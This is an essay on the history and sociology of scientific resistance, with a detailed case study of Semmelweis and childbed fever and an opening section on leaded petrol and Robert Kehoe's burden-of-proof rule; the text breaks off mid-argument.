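# How experts respond to well-founded but unwelcome scientific claims

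## What makes a claim well-founded, unwelcome and resisted

Scientists sometimes reject a claim for years and then find that it was right. Sociologists and historians of science call this resistance to scientific discovery. In the best-known case, most doctors of the mid-nineteenth century did not believe Ignaz Semmelweis when he told them that they were spreading childbed fever among their patients. Other cases come from industry, public health and climate science. Experts also reject a great many alarming claims that turn out to be false, and few people remember those. Telling the two kinds of claim apart matters now in artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers warn that advanced systems could cause human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss of human control. Others think the warnings are unfounded, and the question remains unsettled.

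### Three definitions

A claim is *well-founded* if, when someone made it, there was evidence for it that a fair and competent judge would have taken seriously, even if that evidence fell short of proof. By this definition, a well-founded claim can turn out to be false, and a lucky guess is not well-founded even if it proves correct.

The difficulty is that the fair and competent judge is imaginary, and the modern reader who stands in for that judge already knows the answer. The judgment also depends on exactly what was claimed. In 1951 the geneticist Barbara McClintock reported that some genes move about within the genome. Her fellow geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004), in *resistance to scientific discovery*, a letter to another student of the subject, recalled that no one doubted her data. He thought her interpretations held nuggets of brilliance that unproductive speculation too easily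 overshadowed. A geneticist of the 1950s who accepted the data and doubted the interpretation was judging two separate claims. Later readers tend to merge them because they learned only the part that survived.

A claim is *unwelcome* if accepting it would make the experts who judge it, or those they depend on, lose something, which might be reputation, money, a clear conscience or an established practice. A claim that is merely new only requires them to rethink. Brian Martin (1978), in *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour*, argued that the conventional explanations of how scientists treat unorthodox ideas give too little weight to scientists' links to outside interests and their own vested interest in professional expertise. According to the guide *Strategies for Dissenting Scientists*, scientists welcome an innovation when it falls within established frameworks and threatens no vested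 interest. A claim can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. For example, it could overturn a theory without affecting anyone's livelihood, or fit every accepted theory and still ruin a company.

Almost any new theory is unwelcome to somebody, since established scientists have built careers on the old one, so unwelcomeness comes in degrees. The word is useful only where one can name the loss and the people who would bear it. Evidence of that loss has to come from somewhere other than the rejection itself, such as letters, contracts or company accounts, because hindsight makes it tempting to assume that experts who rejected a claim must have stood to lose by it.

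*Resistance* is rejection or neglect of a claim beyond what the evidence available at the time justified. This is the hardest of the three terms to apply, because reasonable and unreasonable doubters can behave the same way. Bauer, Harré and Jensen (2013) remark in *Resistance and the Practice of Rationality* that what one person calls resistance another calls stubbornness, and that in a different setting it may be wisdom. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives some possible reasons why experts dispute a claim. A company may be paying a scientist to dispute a finding that would hurt its profits, or scientists may be defending their own earlier results no matter what. But experts also disagree because they understand a problem to different depths, have different kinds of expertise, or are working on a question whose best explanation is still debated.

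How much doubt the evidence justified also depends on the *burden of proof*, the (often unstated) rule about which side must supply evidence before practice changes, and on *inductive risk*, the chance of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Demanding strong proof before giving up a harmless practice may be sensible, but the same demand is harder to defend if the practice may be killing people and the alternative is cheap.

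### What scientists expect of each other

To accuse scientists of resisting a claim is to assume some standard of how they ought to behave. The classic statement of that standard is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), in which the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms. Scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it (universalism), and treat findings as common property ("communism", in Merton's own quotation marks). They should work under rules that reward disinterested conduct, whatever their private motives (disinterestedness). They should also suspend judgment for a time and examine every belief by empirical and logical criteria before accepting it (organised scepticism).

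Merton called organised scepticism both a methodological and an institutional mandate. It helps scientists reach the truth, and the scientific community expects it of its members. Scientists are therefore supposed to doubt a new claim for a period, so a delay in accepting it is not by itself evidence of resistance.

Merton inferred the norms from what scientists write, from their habits, and from their indignation when someone breaks the rules. The norms therefore describe what scientists believe they should do, and Merton knew that scientists often do otherwise. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including the physicist Max Planck, signed a manifesto that led scientists on both sides of the war to disparage "enemy" science. Merton thought even this episode upheld the norm of universalism, because each side accused the other of national bias, which is a fault only under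 that norm.

Merton's account leaves room for experts to resist well-founded claims. In discussing organised scepticism, he described science's conflicts with churches, economic groups and the state, but said little there about scientists who decline to suspend judgment on one another's work. His main safeguard, scrutiny by fellow experts, also works against fraud and spurious claims, but it does not help a sound claim that those experts dislike. Merton did note that scientists, unlike physicians and lawyers, have no lay clientele, but the practising doctors who judged Semmelweis's work did have one.

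### Barber's list

Bernard Barber, whom Merton had taught at Harvard in the 1930s, published "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" in *Science* on 1 September 1961. In the subtitle, he wrote that this source of resistance had yet to receive the scrutiny given to religious and ideological ones. The historian I. Bernard Cohen observed in a review of Barber's collected essays that people who imagine scientists welcoming every novelty often ignore the topic (Garfield, 1992, *Science Historian I.B. Cohen Reviews Social Studies of Science*). According to Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Barber found resistance puzzling because it clashes with open-mindedness, which is among the strongest values in science.

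Barber found much of the explanation inside science:

- **Existing theory.** A result that contradicts accepted ideas looks like a mistake.
- **Method.** Scientists distrust work done in a way that their field does not regard as proper.
- **Professional standing.** An unknown gets less of a hearing than an eminent colleague.
- **Specialisation.** Insiders discount people from other fields.
- **Schools.** Followers of one approach close ranks against its rivals.
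- **Age.** Older scientists resist what younger ones propose.

Every item on this list can operate where nobody stands to lose money or to admit having done harm.

The case of Gregor Mendel, the monk whose experiments on hybrid peas later became the foundation of genetics, shows how such a list applies and where it may mislead. Mendel stood outside professional botany, and he brought counting and ratios to a subject that made little use of them. Lederberg put him first among the outstanding cases of "(alleged)" resistance in biology, because he presented his work in 1865 and it was neglected until 1900. Lederberg accepted that account, but Müller-Wille (2018) surveys the arguments and shows that historians are divided. Some hold that Mendel was ahead of his time and that his contemporaries failed to see what he had achieved. Others place him in an older research tradition and deny that he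 was anticipating twentieth-century genetics. If they are right, his first readers could hardly have resisted genetics, because his paper did not contain it.

### Planck's principle

The last item on Barber's list has a more famous advocate in Planck, who wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. This is *Planck's principle*. It makes predictions that could fail, so it is better to treat it as a hypothesis than as the worldly wisdom people usually quote it as. It predicts three things: opponents of a correct theory should seldom change their minds, younger scientists should accept the theory sooner than older ones, and acceptance should spread at about the pace at which one generation replaces another.

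In the slides *obstructions to new ideas*, the mathematician Stephen Smale suggests a reason for such resistance. He guesses that a scientist's picture of the field matures early, perhaps by age thirty, much as a first language does, and that later ideas fall outside it almost by definition.

Quantum theory, Planck's own greatest discovery, does not fit his principle neatly. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi estimated that the theory took eleven years from 1900 to gain final acceptance, according to a passage from a book about him that Mars Hill Audio reproduces. That is too short for a generation of physicists to die off, so many of those who accepted the theory must have been working before it appeared. This is only one case, but researchers have since tested the principle on much larger numbers of scientists.

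### A theory that threatened nobody

Polanyi had his own experience of rejection, and it separates resistance from unwelcomeness about as cleanly as a real case can. In 1914 he proposed a theory of adsorption, the process by which molecules of a gas collect on a solid surface. He assumed that the surface attracts the gas, and that the strength of the attraction depends only on distance. Close to the surface the attraction compresses the gas. If P is the pressure far away, T the temperature, R the gas constant and ε the attraction (measured as energy per mole) at some distance, then at equilibrium the local pressure is P·exp(ε/RT). Where this reaches the saturation pressure P₀, at which the gas turns to liquid, it condenses. The liquid film therefore extends out to the distance at which

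ε = RT ln(P₀/P).

Raising P makes the right-hand side smaller, so a weaker attraction is enough and the film grows thicker. It can grow to many molecules deep.

This contradicted the view of the American chemist Irving Langmuir, who thought the adsorbed gas formed a layer one molecule thick. Polanyi, then working in Hungary, had not heard of Langmuir's theory when he developed his own. He later moved to Germany, the centre of the field, and defended his theory before leading experts, including Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber. Their objection was serious because physicists at the time thought the forces between atoms were electrical, and a first layer of molecules should have screened any further layers from such forces. Quantum mechanics later explained an attraction between neutral atoms that does reach past the first layer, but Polanyi's theory stayed out of favour for decades.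 The dispute ended without a clear verdict, and chemists now use several models of adsorption, which suit different ranges of pressure.

None of the experts who rejected Polanyi's theory would have lost income or had to admit harming anyone by accepting it. Langmuir and his followers had a rival account to defend, as is normal in a scientific dispute. Polanyi himself had the most at stake, as a newcomer trying to make a career among people who thought him wrong. Experts can therefore resist a claim even when it is not unwelcome to them. Even when experts did have something to lose, their rejection of a claim does not show that they rejected it for that reason, since they might have rejected it anyway for reasons of theory or method.

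Polanyi wrote in *Science* in 1963 that scientific method must be "disciplined by an orthodoxy which can permit only a limited degree of dissent", in a passage that Jones reproduces in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*. He thought scientific institutions could not do without the authority of current opinion, and he accepted that it would sometimes suppress a good idea. But he objected to statements like Bertrand Russell's, which credited the triumphs of science to observation and inference in place of authority, because he thought they hid how much authority scientists exercise and how dangerous it is.

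Lederberg, whose own work was recognised early with a Nobel Prize at thirty-three, agreed that resistance is indispensable. But he thought scientists were too quick to dismiss or accept doubtful work outright. He wanted many journals and funders, and some way to discount a single sceptic's veto.

Polanyi's position makes resistance harder to define. He held that even a claim of mere probability expresses a commitment, and so goes beyond the evidence. If he is right, no sharp line separates justified doubt from orthodoxy, and one can only ask how far past the evidence a community went. His defence also looks strongest in a case like his own, where the long delay in accepting his theory of adsorption hurt him but did little damage to anyone else. The same discipline does far more harm when the rejected claim is that a treatment or a product is killing people.

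### Hindsight selection

Most of what people believe about resistance rests on cases like Mendel's, which historians chose because the dissenter won. This *hindsight selection* distorts the picture. Campanario collected instances in which 19 future Nobel laureates met scepticism from fellow scientists and 24 had trouble with journal editors or referees over work that later earned the prize. He drew on autobiographies, Nobel lectures and other documents in which the laureates were directly involved, so the accounts largely give their side. The collection shows that good judges sometimes reject excellent work. It cannot show how often, because it contains no papers that deserved rejection and covers only some of the several hundred people who had won the science prizes by then.

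The individual cases vary. In 1937 *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's first report of the citric acid cycle, a central pathway of metabolism, because it had a backlog of letters that would fill its columns for seven or eight weeks. It offered to keep his until the backlog eased. Baruch Blumberg linked a protein called the Australia antigen to viral hepatitis, and referees at first rejected a longer paper on the subject because he was proposing another "candidate virus" when there were many already. Blumberg was right, but the referees had reason to be skeptical. Suppose twenty groups each announce a hepatitis virus and only one has found it. A referee who rejects all twenty is right nineteen times, but a historian who starts from the list of Nobel laureates sees only the one mistaken rejection.

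Nothing about dissenters themselves seems to identify the ones who will win, either. *Rebels?*, a review of a collection of essays on rebel biologists, concluded that a taxonomy of rebels, if one existed, would look just like a taxonomy of scientists in general. The reviewer also noticed that the contributors still had some sympathy for their subjects.

### Four questions to ask of a case

The remedy is to reconstruct each case as it stood at the time, and to treat failed and successful claims alike. The first step is to establish what evidence the judges could have seen, and in what year it became available to them.

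The next question is who would have lost something if the claim had been accepted, and what they would have lost. The answer should rest on evidence other than people's rejection of the claim.

Another consideration is the length of the delay, which depends on when one starts counting and on what happened in the meantime. Mendel's work was mostly ignored for thirty-five years. When Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported in 1944 that genes are made of DNA, biologists argued about it until about 1953. That was arguably a healthier kind of delay, and Lederberg thought it worse to be ignored than to be disputed.

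The last and often most revealing question is what ended the delay. If a decisive new experiment changed people's minds, their earlier doubt may have been reasonable. If the evidence had hardly changed, and acceptance came when the opponents retired, a government stepped in or a cheaper alternative reached the market, something other than the evidence had probably caused the delay.

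## Semmelweis and childbed fever

Childbed fever, or puerperal fever, is an infection of women who have just given birth, and it killed many in nineteenth-century maternity hospitals. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor working in Vienna, made his clinic's staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply. The popular story, in which other doctors refused to believe that their hands could kill, drove him out of Vienna and went back to their old ways, is only partly true. The hospital's figures and his critics' writings survive, and they show that many critics accepted part of his claim and had respectable reasons for doubting the rest.

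### Two clinics in one hospital

The Vienna General Hospital had run a maternity clinic since 1784 and opened a second in 1833. From about 1840 the first clinic trained medical students and junior doctors, who also performed autopsies, and the second trained midwives, who did not. Three days a week, from four in the afternoon until four the next afternoon, all new patients went to the second clinic. Nobody sorted the women by health, according to the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth*, so the arrangement came close to an experiment.

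| Year | Death rate, first clinic | Death rate, second clinic | Deaths / women, first clinic | Deaths / women, second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 7.8% | 3.5% | 237 / 3,036 | 86 / 2,442 |
| 1842 | 15.8% | 7.6% | 518 / 3,287 | 202 / 2,659 |
| 1843 | 9.0% | 6.0% | 274 / 3,060 | 164 / 2,739 |
| 1844 | 8.2% | 2.3% | 260 / 3,157 | 68 / 2,956 |
| 1845 | 6.9% | 2.0% | 241 / 3,492 | 66 / 3,241 |
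| 1846 | 11.4% | 2.8% | 459 / 4,010 | 105 / 3,754 |
| 1848 (chlorine washing in the first clinic) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 45 / 3,556 | 43 / 3,219 |

The true gap between the two clinics' death rates before 1847 was probably wider than the recorded one. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, reanalysed all of Semmelweis's data and looked for biases. When the fever was at its worst, the first clinic sent its sick patients en masse to other wards, which then recorded the deaths. Another possible bias would have exaggerated the gap. Women dreaded the first clinic and tried to arrive on the second clinic's days, and healthier women may have managed this more often, leaving the first clinic with weaker patients. Nobody recorded the women's health on admission, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it could explain why the clinics'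 death rates drew level in 1847 only if it disappeared that year.

Older figures also suggest a link between dissection and childbed fever. From 1784 to 1822, the clinic's median yearly death rate was 0.8 per cent. In 1823, Johann Klein became professor of obstetrics and made dissecting corpses part of the teaching. Over the next two decades, the rate rose to 12.1 per cent for the two clinics together.

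### How Semmelweis reached his explanation

Semmelweis became Klein's assistant in July 1846. Doctors at the time mostly blamed childbed fever on bad air ("miasma") or on wider influences of weather, earth and sky. Semmelweis reasoned that such influences could not explain the difference between the two clinics, because they stood side by side and should have been affected alike. A government commission had blamed foreigners, poor ventilation and dirty linen. The authorities had also made the two clinics exchange wards, but the deaths moved with the first clinic to its new rooms.

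Semmelweis also dismissed overcrowding, because his monthly tables did not show deaths rising with the number of patients. He seems to have been wrong about this, since Stang and colleagues found that mortality did rise in fuller months when they used only the figures that the transfers had not distorted. Semmelweis considered whether the priest who came to give the last rites was frightening the patients to death. He had the women in the first clinic give birth lying on their sides, as they did in the second, and the death rate stayed the same.

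A few observations did not fit any of these explanations. Women whose labour began slowly nearly always fell ill in the first clinic, while a slow labour did no harm in the second. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to hospital seldom caught the fever, even if they were then admitted to the first clinic.

*Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* recounts that Semmelweis returned from a holiday in Venice in the spring of 1847 to learn that his friend Jakob Kolletschka was dead. A student's scalpel had cut Kolletschka during an autopsy, and he had died of blood poisoning on 13 March. Pathologists found changes in his body that closely resembled those in women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that the disease and its cause were the same. The scalpel had carried matter from a corpse into Kolletschka's blood, and the hands of doctors and students were carrying it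 into the women they examined.

This explained the gap between the clinics, since the midwives touched no corpses. It also explained the odd observations. Semmelweis estimated that a woman whose first stage of labour lasted three days had at least thirty internal examinations. A woman who had delivered in the street had usually passed the placenta by the time she arrived, so the students had no reason to examine her. Deaths peaked in winter, when students practised on corpses before the four o'clock ward round, whereas in summer they did so afterwards because of the heat. Ordinary soap left the smell of the corpse on the hands but chlorine removed it, so in mid-May 1847 Semmelweis made chlorine washing compulsory.

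### The months around May 1847

The yearly table makes the result look cleaner than it was. Stang and colleagues recalculated the first clinic's figures by month:

| Period | Conditions in the first clinic | Deaths / women | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | Frequent autopsies, no chlorine | 2,117 / 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | Few autopsies, no chlorine | 75 / 1,523 | 4.9% |
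| April 1847 | Semmelweis back in post, no chlorine | 57 / 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | Chlorine from mid-month | 36 / 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 – February 1849 | Chlorine | 122 / 6,189 | 2.0% |

The second row is awkward for Semmelweis because deaths had already dropped by more than half before anyone washed in chlorine. In February 1847 the rate was only about 1 per cent. His explanation was that another doctor, Franz Breit, had held the assistant's post that winter, and that Breit and his students seldom went to the morgue. Semmelweis himself dissected regularly, and deaths rose again when he returned on 20 March. If he was right, he had been killing patients himself, and the winter lull supports his theory. A sceptic could reply that he came up with this explanation afterwards, and that the fever came and went anyway.

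After the washing began, the rate was 2.2 per cent in June 1847, 1.2 in July (Stang and colleagues put it at 3) and 1.9 in August. It rose above 4 per cent in the autumn. Semmelweis blamed careless students for September's rate. In October a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb occupied the bed where the ward rounds started, and eleven of the next twelve women examined caught the fever. At that stage he required hand-washing with chlorine only on entering the ward, and with soap between patients. In November a woman with an infected knee seemed to spread the disease through the air of her room. He concluded that decaying matter from a living body could also cause childbed fever, and made everyone disinfect their hands before every examination.

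### Who accepted what, and when

Few people outside Vienna could have known most of this at the time. Ferdinand von Hebra, the editor of a Viennese medical journal, announced Semmelweis's discovery in December 1847 and again in April 1848, when he compared it to Jenner's smallpox vaccine. His first announcement compared the average death rate for April and May 1847, about 18 per cent, with 2.45 per cent afterwards. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, point out that Hebra left out the three months before April, when the rate was low. In April 1849 Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had seen the hand-washing begin, published the yearly results. Semmelweis first described his work in public on 15 May 1850, and his book appeared in October 1860 with 1861 on the title page.

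Some readers thought Semmelweis had only confirmed what they already knew. Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen had argued in 1795 that birth attendants transmitted the disease, and Oliver Wendell Holmes argued the same in Boston in 1843. The Edinburgh obstetrician James Young Simpson told Semmelweis's circle that they must be ignorant of the British literature. A journal notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever* (1852), praised his "overwhelming testimony" that doctors carried the disease from patient to patient. This misstated his theory, which was that any decaying animal matter could cause the fever and that the first source need not be another case of it.

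Carl Braun, who replaced Semmelweis as assistant in 1849 and opposed him for the rest of his career, kept mortality nearly as low as Semmelweis had. Semmelweis wrote that Braun gave up the chlorine washing, and historians long believed that the deaths returned. But Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract*, calculated that from April 1849 to the end of 1853 the first clinic had 66 more deaths than Semmelweis's average rate would have produced. A return to the 1846 death rate would have meant about 2,200 more. (Jadraque and Carter put the 1846 rate at 13.7 per cent. With the 11.4 per cent in the yearly table, the number still exceeds 1,700.) In his best twelve months Braun lost 1.18 per cent of his patients, slightly fewer than Semmelweis in 1848.

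Braun said he enforced the washing strictly, and these figures make that believable, although they cannot separate the effect of washing from that of his other measures. He also barred students from examining women on the same day they had handled a corpse. Braun adopted the practice but rejected the theory behind it. In an 1855 textbook, he listed thirty possible causes of childbed fever, including emotional upset, mistakes in diet and chilling. Infection from corpses was number twenty-eight, but he gave it nearly a third of his discussion of causes.

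Carter (1985) reports in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the Rise of Germ Theory* that reviewers of Semmelweis's book agreed that decaying matter could cause childbed fever and that chlorine helped in such cases. Only Wilhelm Lange of Heidelberg publicly accepted that decaying matter explained every case. Even Joseph Skoda and Karl Rokitansky, the eminent Viennese professors whom popular accounts name as Semmelweis's allies, blamed epidemics of the fever on miasma when officials in Prague consulted them in 1864.

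### The objections with substance

The *Gazette médicale de Paris* replied to Wieger's figures in 1850. Its editors accepted that deaths had fallen after the washing began, but denied that this proved the washing was the cause, given "the capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics". Kadar and Croft argue that this objection was the main reason Semmelweis's theory was rejected, and they show from archival documents that Klein raised it too. The objection was fair, because deaths had also fallen in the winter of 1846–47 without any chlorine. The comparison with the midwives is better evidence against it than the before-and-after figures, because random fluctuations should not give the same clinic fewer deaths for six years running.

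Semmelweis and a colleague introduced decaying matter into rabbits, and some of them developed blood poisoning. Others did not, and he could not explain why. Wieger tried similar experiments and could not infect any of his rabbits. Scholl (2013) argues that Semmelweis's animal experiments were meant to establish how the disease arises, and that they make his case much stronger than the clinical figures alone would.

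Semmelweis had no satisfactory mechanism to offer. Carl Edvard Marius Levy, who ran the maternity hospital in Copenhagen, objected that the amounts of matter left on a doctor's hand were too small to kill anyone. This would have been a good argument about an ordinary poison. Robert Koch later reasoned that if so little matter can kill, it must contain something alive that multiplies in the body, but Semmelweis did not draw that conclusion. Braun was interested in the idea that microscopic parasites cause infectious disease, and suggested that they reached patients through the air. Semmelweis dismissed this, although Braun's guess about what the agent was turned out to be better than his own. Semmelweis had the better guess about how it travelled.

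Of Semmelweis's claims, the one that conflicted most with medical reasoning was that childbed fever has only one cause. Doctors at the time defined a disease by its symptoms or by what they found at autopsy, and many different things can produce the same symptoms. Carter argues that Semmelweis's claim was false by that definition. Semmelweis made it true by redefining childbed fever as the fever that follows when the body absorbs decaying animal matter, which one critic called a verbal trick. Bacteriologists later had great success defining diseases by their causes, but a reader in 1850 could not have foreseen this.

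He also published late. Until 1858 readers had to rely on reports by his friends and students, and Skoda's lecture of October 1849 mentioned corpses as the only source of infection. Semmelweis's book was long and repetitive. *Semmelweiss* (1910), a review of an early biography, treats him as a hero thwarted by prejudice and jealousy, but it also regrets his failure to publicise the discovery, which it says cost many thousands of lives. But delay cannot be the whole explanation, because Wieger described the theory accurately in 1849, including sources of infection other than corpses, and did not persuade the editors in Paris.

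The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki goes further than Carter. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), she argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have made him out to be, and that the long rejection of his views is therefore not puzzling. According to Kadar and Croft, she holds that he had twice before insisted, without success, that he had found the only cause. They reply that he never published an earlier version of his theory, which seems correct. Their claim that the theory never changed is harder to accept, since by their own account he widened it twice in the autumn of 1847. Widening it was a reasonable response to new cases, but it also meant that he attributed each outbreak under the chlorine regime to a new source of infection instead of counting it as evidence against the theory.

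### Klein, politics and the open letters

The claim was both hard to prove and unwelcome to the doctors. Klein had introduced the dissections in 1823, so accepting Semmelweis's explanation meant accepting that his own teaching had killed many hundreds of women. Gustav Adolf Michaelis, who directed the maternity hospital in Kiel, accepted the explanation and adopted the washing. He later killed himself, apparently in part because he felt responsible for the death of a young relative whom he had examined after she gave birth. His case is better evidence of how acceptance could harm a doctor than Klein's refusal is, because Klein's reasons can only be inferred.

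Klein had other reasons to want Semmelweis gone. The historian Erna Lesky showed that younger professors, Skoda and Rokitansky among them, were using Semmelweis's success to weaken Klein and the older faculty. Revolution broke out across the Habsburg empire in 1848, with a national uprising in Hungary, and Klein was close to the ruling house. Breit had received a two-year extension as assistant, but when Semmelweis's term ended in March 1849, Klein gave the post to Braun. Semmelweis then waited eighteen months for permission to teach, and left Vienna abruptly a few days after he got it. Klein's power over appointments explains why Semmelweis lost his job, but not why obstetricians in Paris or Copenhagen, who did not depend on Klein, were unconvinced.

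Some writers have blamed Semmelweis himself. In the early 1860s he wrote open letters to leading obstetricians and called them murderers, which probably alienated readers, but by then his theory had been in dispute for over ten years. The surgeon and author Sherwin Nuland thought he had offended colleagues with his arrogance from the start, but Jadraque and Carter found little sign of this in the writings of people who knew him in Vienna. One fellow student remembered "a jolly companion", and two other colleagues called him genial.

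### What changed practice

Doctors in Vienna adopted the new practice in 1847 and apparently kept it under a man who disputed the theory behind it. Elsewhere it spread unevenly. Ede Flórián Birly, the professor of obstetrics in Pest, went on treating childbed fever as a bowel disorder and purging his patients. Semmelweis lost only 8 of 933 patients to the fever at a small hospital in the same city between 1851 and 1855.

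Opinion in Vienna began to shift while Semmelweis was still alive. Joseph Späth, who ran the midwives' clinic and had opposed him, compiled his own statistics and changed his mind. In 1864 he wrote that every obstetrician now believed Semmelweis was right, whatever they might say in public. He couldn't prove this, but his own conversion counts against Planck's principle. Around the same time, Braun's assistant Carl Mayrhofer, using a better microscope that Braun had obtained for him, found micro-organisms in the discharges of more than a hundred women with the fever. He grew them in solution, filtered them out and injected them into rabbits, which died. Mayrhofer, like Braun, at first thought the organisms travelled through the air, but by 1865 he had concluded that examiners' fingers usually carried them. Braun was still blaming the air in 1881. Medicine later went too far in rejecting airborne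 transmission, as the dispute over COVID-19 showed.

Semmelweis died in an asylum in August 1865. Doctors generally came to accept his claim over the next two decades, along with the germ theory. Louis Pasteur grew streptococcus from the blood of a woman with childbed fever about thirty years after the first chlorine washing, and Joseph Lister's antiseptic methods spread through surgery. *Searching for Semmelweis* reports that Lister said Semmelweis's work had not influenced him. Doctors had the same mortality figures from Vienna as before, but they now had a theory that explained them, which suggests that the missing mechanism had been a real obstacle and not just an excuse.

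### The "Semmelweis reflex"

People now use the term *Semmelweis reflex* for an automatic tendency to reject new evidence because it contradicts established beliefs or norms. The term's origin is uncertain. Robert Anton Wilson used it in *The Game of Life*, which he wrote with Timothy Leary, and defined it as mob behaviour that punishes the discovery of an important scientific fact.

The reception of Semmelweis is a poor example of the "Semmelweis reflex". Braun wrote a long, detailed critique but continued the chlorine washing. The editors in Paris raised a standard statistical objection. Some items on Barber's list of sources of resistance do apply, such as the low standing of a junior assistant and the novelty of arguing from tables of deaths, but these slow the acceptance of false claims as well as true ones. The term also assumes that the rejected claim was right, because people don't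 apply it to doctors who reject claims that later turn out to be wrong.

Some doctors still resisted, in the sense that their doubt went beyond the evidence, and they resisted the practice more than the theory. Washing in chlorine was cheap, and if it did not work, doctors would have only wasted some effort and made their hands sore. Roughly one patient in ten would go on dying if it did work and they ignored it. Doctors could try it without believing in a single cause, as Braun showed. Those who did not try it are much harder to defend than those who disputed the theory. After Semmelweis's death, mortality at the university clinic in Pest rose sixfold to 6 per cent under his successor, and the city's physicians neither protested nor held an inquiry.

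## Lead in petrol

In late October 1924, five workers died and 35 fell severely ill at a Standard Oil laboratory in Elizabeth, New Jersey. Many had tremors and hallucinations. They had been making tetraethyl lead, a liquid that stops petrol from "knocking" (burning unevenly in the engine) and allows more powerful cars. General Motors had discovered this use for it a few years earlier, and leaded petrol had been on sale since February 1923. Workers had also died at two other plants. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, puts the total at 13 to 15 deaths, while Kovarik, in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts at least 17.

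Everyone agreed that the concentrated additive could kill, but they disagreed about whether car exhaust would slowly poison the general public. Semmelweis could cite his hospital's death rates, but in 1924 nobody had comparable figures for exhaust. For the next forty years, the companies that profited from the additive funded most of the research that could have produced such figures.

### The first studies

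In 1923 General Motors agreed to fund an investigation by the US Bureau of Mines, which would lend its laboratories and its name. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, traced the contract through the government's archives. At first the Bureau was fairly free to publish its conclusions. In June 1924 the company gained the right to see manuscripts for "comment and criticism". Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, had the word "approval" added, which gave it a veto over a government study. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case newspapers obtained them.

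The day after the fifth worker died in New Jersey, the Bureau reported that it had found no danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, called the report inadequate. Emery Hayhurst then assured readers of the fuel's "complete safety" in an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health*. Hayhurst was a respected official in Ohio's health department and sat on the journal's editorial committee. Readers had no way of knowing that he was also a consultant to Ethyl.

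### The conference of 1925

Hugh Cumming, the US Surgeon General, called a conference of industrialists, doctors and trade unionists for 20 May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead, said that one could control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country. A spokesman for Ethyl called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God".

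Robert Kehoe, a young doctor from Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired the year before, made the argument that prevailed. He promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed it was an actual hazard. Until then, he said, such a useful product should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinion". This is Kehoe's rule, which puts the burden of proving harm on critics.

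The medical director of a New York hospital proposed the opposite rule, that the fuel should stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown it was not poisonous. He had treated 39 of the New Jersey workers, some of whom had lead in their stools but no symptoms. He suspected that many more people might be poisoned without anyone knowing.

Neither rule is workable if taken literally, since nobody can prove a substance harmless. Most of the public health officials sided with Kehoe, and in 1925 they had some reason to, because the critics knew that lead was a cumulative poison but had no measurements of harm from exhaust. Their claim was well-founded but unproven. Kehoe's rule was flawed because it let sales continue while the evidence came in, so the public bore the risk of a wrong answer. His promise was also unenforceable. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm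 of "Show Me the Data"*, adds that a company which controls most of the data can always find some uncertainty in a critic's study.

Ethyl suspended sales that May, and the Surgeon General appointed seven scientists to investigate at public expense. They were independent of the company, and one of them, David Edsall of Harvard, had criticised the Bureau of Mines report. In seven months they examined 252 men in Ohio: 134 drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, 57 who did not, and 61 workers from factories with heavy lead dust. They found "no good grounds" for a ban.

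A study of working men with at most a couple of years' exposure could not detect slow damage or any damage to children. The committee knew its study was limited. Howell, Chesley and colleagues warned in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (1926) that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, and they urged Congress to pay for further research. The Public Health Service instead followed Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay, and sales resumed in 1926.

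### Kehoe's case for safety

Kehoe became the medical director of Ethyl and head of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. According to Nriagu, the lead industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of his research, and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. Industry funding does not make a result false, but almost no one else was paying for research on lead, so few people could have found Kehoe's mistakes. He boasted that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of exposure.

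His argument went roughly as follows:

1. Lead occurs naturally in soil, plants and animals, so people have always had some in their bodies.
2. The body excretes about as much lead as it takes in, so under ordinary conditions lead does not build up.
3. Poisoning begins only above a threshold. Kehoe had never found it at the onset of illness in anyone with less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood, or 0.8 parts per million (ppm). Ordinary people had much less.
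4. Leaded petrol is therefore safe until someone shows otherwise.

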